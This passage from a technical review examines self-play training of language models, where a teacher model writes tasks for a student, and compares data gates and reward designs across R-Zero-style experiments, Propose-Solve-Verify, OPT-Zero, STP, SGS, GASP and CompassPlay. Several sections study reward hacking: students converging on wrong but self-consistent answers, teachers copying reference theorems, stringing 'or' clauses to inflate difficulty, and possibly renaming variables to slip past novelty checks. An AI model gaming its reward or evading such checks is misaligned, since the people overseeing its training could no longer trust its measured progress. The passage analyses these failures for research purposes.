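R-Zero's filter is an example of a data gate, a rule that decides which proposed tasks enter the student's training data. Pu and colleagues argue that the gate determines whether self-play remains stable, and that the rewards matter much less. They tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base, in both roles, to predict the output of Python programs. Their experiment varied three things:

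- **The gate.** When it was on, a program entered the training data only if it ran without an error and gave the same output twice. When it was off, every proposal that the system could parse got in.
- **The student's reward.** The system either compared each answer with the program's true output or rewarded it by the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
- **The teacher's reward.** This was always 1 − p̂, estimated from eight attempts. The system marked those attempts against either the true output or the output that the teacher had claimed.

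They repeated the experiment on a twin task in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number output. The model could not have seen the language before, and programs written in it cannot behave unpredictably. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Teacher's reward uses | Student's reward uses | Gate | Python | Twin task |
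|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

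On Python, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it ended close to zero. The same split appeared on tests of predicting a program's input and of writing code. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. On the twin task, only students rewarded for agreement fell clearly below their starting accuracy.

### Two routes to collapse

Students rewarded for agreement collapsed because they could agree on wrong answers. Suppose a student gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each answer's expected reward is roughly its probability, and the average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Only the most common answer has an above-average reward, so only that answer becomes more probable, whether or not it is right. Once all 16 attempts agree, each has an advantage of zero, so training on them does not move the student away from that answer.

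Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the student's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, the gap on Python reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the student agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. With the gate, the gap stayed near zero, presumably because the student's most common answer was often correct when a program had a definite output. But the gate does not remove the trap, because a student that answered 0 to every question would still get the full agreement reward.

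Students graded against true outputs collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the teacher wrote Python programs whose output depended on details such as the arbitrary order in which Python stores a set. As with the coin flip, even a student that understood the code perfectly could not predict the answer. The twin language has no such programs, which explains why these students stayed near their starting accuracy in that language.

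This explains why learning stopped on Python, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero, since random marks don't consistently push the student towards worse answers. The same network was both teacher and student, so the teacher's updates may have contributed to the fall.

### Why did a better-informed teacher make things worse?

When the gate was off and the student was rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner if the teacher's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a teacher with access to true outputs writes cleaner programs, which make agreement easier for the student to reach.

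The rewards suggest a simpler explanation. When all the student's attempts agree on a wrong answer, the student gets its maximum reward. If the teacher's reward uses the true output, p̂ is 0 and the teacher gets its maximum too. A teacher whose reward uses its own claimed output depends less on such mistakes, because it can earn the maximum on any program by claiming an output that the student won't give.

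The effect is also uncertain because it rests on the speed of two individual runs. On the twin task, the better-informed teacher's student ended with an accuracy of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other teacher's student, so the better-informed teacher did less harm by final accuracy.

### Letting some bad programs through

Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate, which had probability ε of admitting each program that failed the check. Both roles used the rewards that don't depend on true outputs.

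With ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, then dropped to 0.004 at ε = 0.40. The average over several kinds of test did not show this collapse, since it was 0.329 at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The training gap showed the problem much earlier than either test score.

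The share of bad tasks in the training data depends on both the leak rate ε and how many programs fail the check. If half of them fail, bad programs make up about 5% of the admitted tasks at ε = 0.05 and 29% at ε = 0.40. If nine in ten fail, the shares are 31% and 78%. A teacher that learns to write more failing programs can therefore sharply raise the share of bad tasks even if the leak rate stays the same.

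In a further run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at ε = 0.05. The student kept up with the strictly gated run until step 400, but at step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strictly gated run. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, where the same leak rate did almost no harm when it applied from the start. Leaks may be more harmful later in training, or individual runs may vary a lot. If runs do vary that much, the point at which training collapses could be far from this experiment's estimate.

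A strict gate can let too few tasks through. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the teacher's proposals entered the training data, and learning stalled once the student had exhausted the stored tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to a limit on difficulty rather than to the validity check, and letting more invalid programs through did not help.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

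Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The Python results support the first claim well. The second depends heavily on the teacher's reward, which had the same shape in every run.

As defined in the paper, 1 − p̂ gives the teacher its maximum reward when the student always fails, whereas Absolute Zero's reward would be zero. With the gate off, the teacher could therefore earn the most for programs that crash and have no correct output. The experiment removed the gate but kept a reward that strongly encourages the tasks the gate is meant to block, so its results can't establish how a more sensible reward would have performed. A better reward probably wouldn't have prevented the collapse on Python, because unpredictable programs can have intermediate success rates and earn the teacher a reward under any difficulty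 formula. But it might have made the collapse slower or less complete.

The gate checks a program by running it, which also produces the correct output. The result that a student can learn from agreement alone therefore applies only where the correct answers are available anyway, and using those answers gave slightly better accuracy on Python (0.71 compared with 0.67). R-Zero has no such check for its questions.

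The twin task offers weaker evidence. Pu and colleagues count a score of 0.60 as learning and 0.58 as staying at the baseline, but the test has 150 expressions, so the difference is three expressions. They used one model and two closely related tasks, reported no repeat runs, and left out one of the eight possible combinations. In the missing combination, the gate is on, the student's reward uses true outputs, and the teacher's reward uses the teacher's own claims.

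### Two runs do not prove that a program is predictable

Zhao and colleagues use a similar check in Absolute Zero, which also runs each new program twice. This catches programs that crash and many that behave unpredictably, but a program that prints the result of a fair coin flip would still pass half the time, when both runs give the same output. Ten runs would lower that chance to about 0.2%. Banning packages that generate random numbers would take less computation but would not rule out every source of unpredictability.

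If a coin-flip program passes, the system records one of its outputs as the correct answer. The student may memorize that answer if the task comes up often enough, which would raise its success rate without teaching it anything about other programs.

### Tasks with a proof attached

*Propose, Solve, Verify* uses formal verification to avoid accepting wrong answers. The teacher writes a specification, a mathematical description of the inputs a program may receive and the output it must produce. The student writes a Rust program and a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Ordinary tests cover only some inputs, so an incorrect program can pass them.

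Verus never accepts a program that breaks its specification, but it sometimes rejects a correct one because it cannot complete the proof. Such a rejection would count as a failure under GRPO, making the correct program less likely. The student therefore trains only on programs that Verus has accepted. No program can be accepted for an impossible specification, so these tasks waste computation but never enter training.

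The teacher receives no reward in this system. Its prompt contains earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the student's success rate, and an instruction to write a new one at a given level. The table shows the percentage of specifications that a 3-billion-parameter student solved in one attempt, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
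|---|---|---|---|
| Original specifications only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Full system | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Full system without verified solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Full system without difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |

When the student trained on all its solutions, right or wrong, the new specifications were almost no better than the original ones. Removing the difficulty labels did much less harm. The labels gave the teacher only loose control over difficulty, as the student solved 55% of the specifications meant to be easy and 36% of those meant to be hard.

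A separate check removes specifications that do not compile, which made up more than half of the distinct ones. Without this check, the student would learn the same things, because nobody can solve an invalid specification, but its attempts would take about 2.1 times as much compute.

Formal verification guarantees that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is worth solving. For example, if a specification permits no inputs, every program satisfies it.

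### Multiplying the reward by validity

A teacher's reward can also include the validity check. *J-Zero* (2026) warns that rewarding difficulty alone may lead to malformed tasks, and includes terms in the teacher's reward to discourage them. If such a term is subtracted, a malformed task may still get a positive reward when its reward for difficulty is larger than the penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero when a task is malformed prevents this.

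Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, use multiplication in OPT-Zero, a system for optimization problems such as planning a factory's production. The teacher writes a mathematical model of a problem, code that solves it and a story that describes it in words. The student sees only the story. The teacher's reward is

validity × correctness × structure.

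- Validity is 1 if a standard optimization program finds a best solution to the model, and 0 otherwise. A problem that demands 50 tables but provides wood for only 40 therefore earns nothing.
- Correctness is 1 if the teacher's own code finds the same best value, and 0.3 if it does not.
- Structure ranges from 0.2 to 1. It is higher for problems with enough variables and constraints that depend on one another.

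The student's success rate affects the structure score, although it does not appear in this formula. After each round, the system moves its targets for the number of variables and constraints towards the numbers in problems that the student solved more than 25% but at most 75% of the time. A data gate also removes invalid problems and those that the student solved in none or all of eight attempts.

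Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in this way and tested it on 1,492 problems.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% |
| Teacher not trained | 84.3% |
| Teacher rewarded 1 or 0 | 86.9% |
| Full reward | 90.3% |

Training the teacher with a reward of only 1 or 0 raised the result by 2.6 points over an untrained teacher, and the detailed reward added another 3.4. Most of the overall improvement came without training the teacher. The gate removed invalid problems in these versions too, so the results don't show that validity is unimportant. Including validity in the reward mainly helps the teacher waste fewer proposals.

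Jiang and colleagues also tested a reward based on the success rate, and it did worse than theirs on all six sets of test problems. However, they trained the teacher for that reward with a different algorithm, which learns from pairs of better and worse examples. That teacher's student solved about 81% of the problems on average, weighted by the size of each set, which is fewer than with an untrained teacher. This suggests a problem with the training procedure, so the comparison is weak evidence about success-rate rewards in general.

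In OPT-Zero, the optimization program checks the mathematical model, but nothing in the reward checks that the story describes the same problem. For example, a story might not make clear whether a factory can produce half a table. If the student assumes that it can in some attempts and that it can't in others, only some of its answers will match the recorded one, and the ambiguous problem will pass the gate as one of intermediate difficulty.

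## Repetitive and irrelevant tasks

A task can be solvable, correctly marked and of the right difficulty, and still be nearly worthless because the student has practised many others like it or because it has nothing to do with what the student should learn. A teacher with a difficulty reward earns as much for such tasks as for useful ones.

### How ten kinds of task become one

Suppose the teacher can write ten types of task, and each type currently earns it a reward of 0.5. If it writes type *i* with probability πᵢ, its expected reward is

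Σ πᵢ · 0.5 = 0.5,

whatever the probabilities are. A teacher that covers all ten types earns exactly as much as one that writes only geometry questions, because no term in the sum depends on whether the tasks differ.

Nothing therefore corrects an accidental preference. Suppose geometry has a probability of 0.28 and the other nine types 0.08 each. If the teacher keeps a score for each type and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the usual method, the policy gradient changes the score of type *i* at a rate proportional to

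πᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the reward for that type and r̄ is the teacher's average reward. With equal rewards, this is zero for every type, so the preference for geometry stays. In practice the rewards are noisy, so the probabilities drift at random. Once a type has become very rare, the teacher hardly ever writes it, and it has little chance to earn the rewards that would bring it back.

The factor πᵢ also favors types that are already common. If geometry and algebra exceed the average reward by the same small amount, geometry's score rises 3.5 times as fast as algebra's. If one type keeps earning even slightly more than the others, the teacher does best by writing only that type. For example, if geometry earned 0.51 and the other types 0.50, writing only geometry would raise the teacher's expected reward by less than 0.01 compared with an even mixture.

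The student's progress does little to stop the teacher from repeating one kind of task. As the student practices geometry questions, they become easier and earn the teacher less reward, but the teacher can restore the reward by writing harder geometry questions. A difficulty reward encourages this, so tasks can keep getting harder while their range shrinks.

Repetition limits how much the toy student improves across problem types. In this example, the student has a separate skill for each of ten types, all starting at 0, and is tested on one problem of each type with difficulty 2. It solves 12% of them at first. Gaining 20 units of skill spread evenly over the ten types raises this to 50%, while gaining all 20 in geometry raises it to only 21%.

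Researchers call this narrowing "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse." Sundaram and colleagues report that rewarding the student's measured improvement, as SOAR does, reliably avoids it.

### Alice's preferred direction

Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported the problem in 2017. They explain that Alice is trained to maximize her expected reward, which favors finding the single hardest task for Bob over covering the range of tasks that are hard for him.

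A plot from SwimmerGather, the experiment with the swimming worm, shows where Alice stopped and handed over to Bob at different stages of one training run. The positions changed as Bob learned, but Alice had a preferred direction. She mostly taught him to move that way, when ideally she would have taught him to get from any place to any other.

This experiment already used an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its actions. But the bonus applies to each movement separately, so Alice can vary her movements a lot and still end up in the same part of the pool.

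Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest using several Alices, but this depends on discouraging them from behaving alike. Otherwise they would earn no less by all swimming the same way, as with the ten types. More generally, the paper suggests looking for objectives that encourage Alice to cover a wider range of behaviour, but does not test any.

### Varied tasks can be useless too

Even a varied set of calendar puzzles would do little for a student that should be learning geometry. Tasks on the right subject can also be useless. A teacher can make an easy question hard by adding conditions and awkward numbers until the student loses track half the time, but the student then mostly practises keeping track of details.

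Irrelevant practice can do harm. In the light-and-door maze from 2017, the target task always starts in the dark, and the agent has to turn on the light. If the undo game also usually starts in the dark, Alice turns the light on and Bob has to turn it off. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that this biases Bob strongly against turning the light on, which makes the target task especially hard. When they varied the probability that self-play starts in the dark from 0.1 to 0.9, the benefit of self-play shrank as its tasks became biased against the target task.

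A program can detect repetitive tasks by comparing the teacher's tasks with one another, but it can detect irrelevant tasks only by comparing them with something outside the game.

### Penalties, filters and coverage

R-Zero lowers its teacher's reward for questions that resemble each other. To see how such a penalty works, suppose it equals λ times the share of the batch that belongs to the same type. If every type earns *r* before the penalty, the teacher's expected reward is

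r − λ Σ πᵢ².

The sum is 1 if the teacher writes only one type of task and 0.1 if it writes ten types equally often. With r = 1 and λ = 1, the teacher's reward is 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

With the penalty, a small reward advantage for one task type leads to only a small preference for it. Suppose geometry tasks receive 0.1 more reward than the other types before the penalty. Policy gradient training then settles at 19% geometry tasks and 9% of each other type, where all types receive the same reward after the penalty.

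A coverage term rewards the teacher for variety across all its tasks. A common choice is the entropy of the task distribution, −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, which is 0 for a single task type and 2.3 for an even mixture of ten. Unlike Alice's bonus, the coverage term applies to finished tasks. The earlier setter-and-judge method and CuSP both included a term that rewards varied goals, and their students generally did much worse without it.

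A penalty that compares tasks only within a batch can't detect repeats from earlier batches. *GASP* describes a filter that compares each new question with every previously accepted question. The filter converts the text and code of each question into a vector and rejects a new question if its cosine similarity to any earlier one exceeds 0.95.

The filter mainly made the results vary less between runs. With it, the student solved 33.7% of the test problems at least once in 20 attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across three runs. Without it, the average was 33.0%, but the standard deviation was 1.5. *GASP* attributes the larger spread to diversity collapse in some of the runs, which is consistent with random drift. The filter also makes each iteration take more compute, since the teacher has to keep writing questions until one is new enough.

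### When the teacher copied its reference

CompassPlay's comparison with reference tasks should keep the teacher's tasks relevant. In the Lean experiment, however, the reference was the proof of the theorem that the teacher saw, so the teacher could get a cosine similarity close to 1 by repeating that theorem.

*CompassPlay* measures copying with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. A conjecture counts as a copy if this similarity exceeds 0.8. With the cosine reward alone, the share of copies among eligible conjectures reached 96% at round 75. With the difficulty reward, it was below 1% by round 40. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% of the conjectures were exact copies apart from names and spacing.

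The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J).

Suppose a conjecture and the original theorem each have ten distinct tokens and share nine. Then *J* = 9/11 = 0.82, and a cosine of 0.99 gives a reward of 0.18. A conjecture with a cosine of 0.4 and *J* = 0.5 gets a slightly higher reward, 0.20. With the novelty factor, the share of copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

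When the cosine is negative, the factor has the odd effect of reducing the teacher's penalty for a harmful task if the task is a copy. A conjecture with a cosine of −0.4 earns −0.2 if *J* is 0.5 but only −0.04 if *J* is 0.9. A copy should normally have a positive cosine, so this may rarely matter.

The next table shows how many more target theorems each version had proved than the version with the difficulty reward, averaged over rounds 15 to 115.

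| Teacher's reward | Share of copies at round 115 | Extra theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone worked less well than rewarding difficulty, as expected if a novel task isn't necessarily useful. More surprisingly, a teacher that produced mostly copies did no worse. The student didn't depend entirely on the teacher, though, because it also attempted every unproved target theorem in each round. The differences are also small compared with the roughly 2,000 theorems the student eventually proved, and each version ran only once.

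### Matching conjectures to unproved theorems

*STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) addresses both repetition and irrelevance in theorem proving. A single language model acts as both teacher and student. As teacher, it receives a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses, and writes a related conjecture. The system removes duplicate inputs and randomly drops some that use an overly common lemma.

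The model then learns to write more conjectures like the ones that pass these tests:

- The student proves the conjecture in some attempts, but in no more than a quarter of them.
- The proof uses the lemma that the teacher saw.
- The conjecture passes an "elegancy" filter, which removes conjectures that are hard only because they are artificially complicated.

These tests judge each conjecture separately, so a thousand similar ones could all pass. Dong and Ma therefore also match the conjectures to the remaining unproved theorems using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that items in one collection must move to turn it into the other.

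Suppose 60% of the unproved theorems are about inequalities and 40% about number theory, while 90 of the teacher's 100 conjectures are about inequalities and the other ten about number theory. If the system could weight the conjectures freely, it would best match the unproved theorems by giving the ten number-theory conjectures 40% of the total weight. Each would then count six times as much as a conjecture about inequalities. Scoring conjectures only on relevance would not correct the imbalance, because every conjecture about inequalities is relevant to some unproved theorem.

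In Lean, the student proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems, after generating about 241 million proofs. The previous best result, about 13%, came from another team's system, so the conjectures alone don't explain the doubling. That system used expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own correct proofs. Dong and Ma also ran their own comparison of STP with expert iteration, and STP's results improved much faster as the number of generated proofs grew.

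Their experiment in Isabelle, another proof language, suggests why. At one point in training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements succeeded, or about one in 19,000. The student proved at least 47% of the teacher's conjectures, which gave it far more successful proofs to learn from.

STP may not have eliminated repetition. In its discussion of earlier work, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists mode collapse among STP's problems and notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems are diverse.

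### Long conjectures and a guide to stop them

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that self-play with language models stops improving because the teacher learns to write artificially complex problems. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), shows the teacher an unproved theorem and asks for a simpler, related one. It does this for every theorem still unproved, so the prompts themselves spread the teacher's work over the whole collection. The teacher's reward is

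difficulty × guide score.

The difficulty term is 1 − p̂, or 0 if the student never succeeds or if p̂ is among the highest 30% in the batch. The guide is a language model that scores each problem between 0 and 1. It gives high scores to clearly stated problems related to the unproved theorem, with a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions. A convoluted problem with p̂ = 1/8 and a guide score of 0.1 has a reward of about 0.09, while a clean one with p̂ = 1/2 and a score of 0.9 has a reward of 0.45.

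The teacher, student and guide all started from a prover with 7 billion parameters. The guide stayed fixed during self-play. The student attempted each of 3,323 theorems eight times per round.

Without the guide, the teacher eventually began writing long conclusions made of many statements joined by "or". These appeared in over 80% of its problems, compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the target theorems.

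A plausible reason is that "or" makes a conjecture more likely to be true. If each part has a 20% chance of being true, a conjecture that joins ten independent parts with "or" has an 89% chance. The student still has to work out which part to prove, so the problem can be hard without requiring any new mathematics. This gives the teacher an easy way to earn a difficulty reward.

Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each version's progress to estimate the share of theorems it would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1% for SGS, which includes the guide, and 65.5% for the version without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so a gap of 1.6 points is only modest evidence that the guide helps. SGS was also ahead throughout training, although the version without the guide gave the student more solvable problems to train on.

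Giving the teacher an unproved theorem seems to have mattered more. Without either a theorem or a guide score, the teacher still wrote many suitably difficult problems, but the student did no better on the target theorems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that suitable difficulty alone is not enough. With both additions, the estimated final share was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

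Keeping the teacher fixed is a simpler way to prevent it from collapsing. A fixed teacher worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than a trained teacher, even one without the guide. The student soon mastered the kinds of problems the fixed teacher wrote, which left fewer useful ones.

Two other results for SGS are weaker than they sound. The student proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, but ordinary reinforcement learning scores zero on this set by definition, and its run was about half as long. The student also overtook a related 671-billion-parameter model, but that model had only four attempts at each theorem and did not train on the theorems during the experiment.

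The student's attempts can lose variety too. Bailey and colleagues trained the student with CISPO, a method that compares attempts within a group, and found that the student's attempts became nearly identical. The student then solved most problems either always or never, so the teacher had almost no reward to learn from. SGS with CISPO did no better than CISPO alone.

### Hard coding problems as goalposts

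*GASP* applies a similar idea to programming. Its teacher works from 146 "goalposts", real contest problems that the starting model never solved in 100 attempts, even after several rounds of reinforcement learning. They were among 601 problems set aside for training from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems.

The teacher first sees a goalpost and writes an easier version, the "lemma". It then sees only the lemma and writes a harder version, the "lift". Hiding the goalpost at this stage encourages the teacher to raise the difficulty gradually instead of copying details from the original. The rewards are

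lemma: [4p(1 − p)]⁵ if p is between 0.3 and 0.7

lift: 10p · [(1 − p)/0.9]⁹ if p is between 0.1 and 0.5

and −0.5 outside these ranges. The first peaks at a success rate of 0.5 and the second at 0.1.

In one example, the goalpost is to find how far someone in iron armour can walk on a grid without being stopped by magnets. The lemma is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift adds diagonal connections. All three involve finding which cells are connected.

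The next table gives the percentage of 216 later LiveCodeBench problems that each student solved, with the standard deviation across three runs where available. All students started from the same 7-billion-parameter coder model.

| Training | One attempt | At least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.55 | 29.68 |
| Absolute Zero | 17.49 | 31.15 |
| GASP | 18.26 ± 0.68 | 33.69 ± 0.28 |
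| 601 real problems | 18.91 ± 1.40 | 33.10 ± 0.12 |
| GASP and real problems | 19.93 ± 0.88 | 34.46 ± 0.34 |

GASP's lead over Absolute Zero in the last column is five or six problems. The comparison probably favors GASP, because the score for each GASP run comes from the saved version that did best on these same test problems. Absolute Zero's score comes from a single published model, which Zhao and colleagues chose for its results on a wider set of benchmarks.

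GASP's students also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at some point, although each run solved only three to six. Students often failed a problem at the check after they had solved it. The goalposts were chosen because the other methods had failed to solve them, so some of GASP's advantage could be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of going unsolved in 100 attempts.

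The intermediate step seems to help with the goalposts. A version whose teacher wrote hard variants directly solved only two goalposts, although it did nearly as well on the test problems, solving 33.37% in 20 attempts.

### The cost of guidance

A novelty factor based on shared words can miss copies whose variables have been renamed. *CompassPlay* checked the version with the novelty factor and found that 1.5% of conjectures counted as copies by their original wording. After names were standardized, 4.5% were near-copies, even by a stricter threshold. The teacher may not have learned to evade the measure, since the difficulty reward alone produced the same pattern (0.5% and 2.5%). But renaming variables would increase the reward, so longer training might make it more common. GASP's filter has a similar weakness, because putting an old problem in a new story could lower the measured similarity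 enough to pass.

The guide in SGS is harder to fool with a change of names, but it depends on what people thought to look for. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after reading the teacher's problems from a long trial run and identifying faults for the guide to mark down. The teacher's later problems avoided long conclusions and chains of "or", but the guide's instructions favoured simple conclusions from the start, so this does not show that the guide would catch a fault nobody had noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kinds of problem that help will change as the student learns.

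Dos Santos, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Based Automated Conjecturing for Neural Theorem Proving*, instead select conjectures by how much they help a prover solve a set of difficult problems. Like SOAR's reward, this method relies less on anyone's idea of a good problem, but it still requires a set of difficult problems.

That requirement removes part of self-play's appeal. Absolute Zero began with one trivial program, while SGS needed thousands of theorem statements. STP needed a large set of statements and libraries of human-written proofs to prepare the model. GASP used only 146 goalposts, but finding them took several complete training runs on real problems.

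Anyone who has such problems can also train the student on them directly. In GASP's experiments, this worked about as well as guided self-play, and combining the two gave the best averages. In SGS, guided self-play clearly beat direct training, perhaps because many of the theorems were too hard to provide any training signal. Neither SGS nor GASP needs worked solutions to its target problems, and unsolved problems are easier to collect than solved ones.

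A fixed set of problems also is no longer a useful guide once the student can solve them. *GASP* leaves open how to replace goalposts the student has reached. If people supply new ones, the system still depends on human data, and if the teacher chooses them, it needs another way to tell which problems are worth solving.
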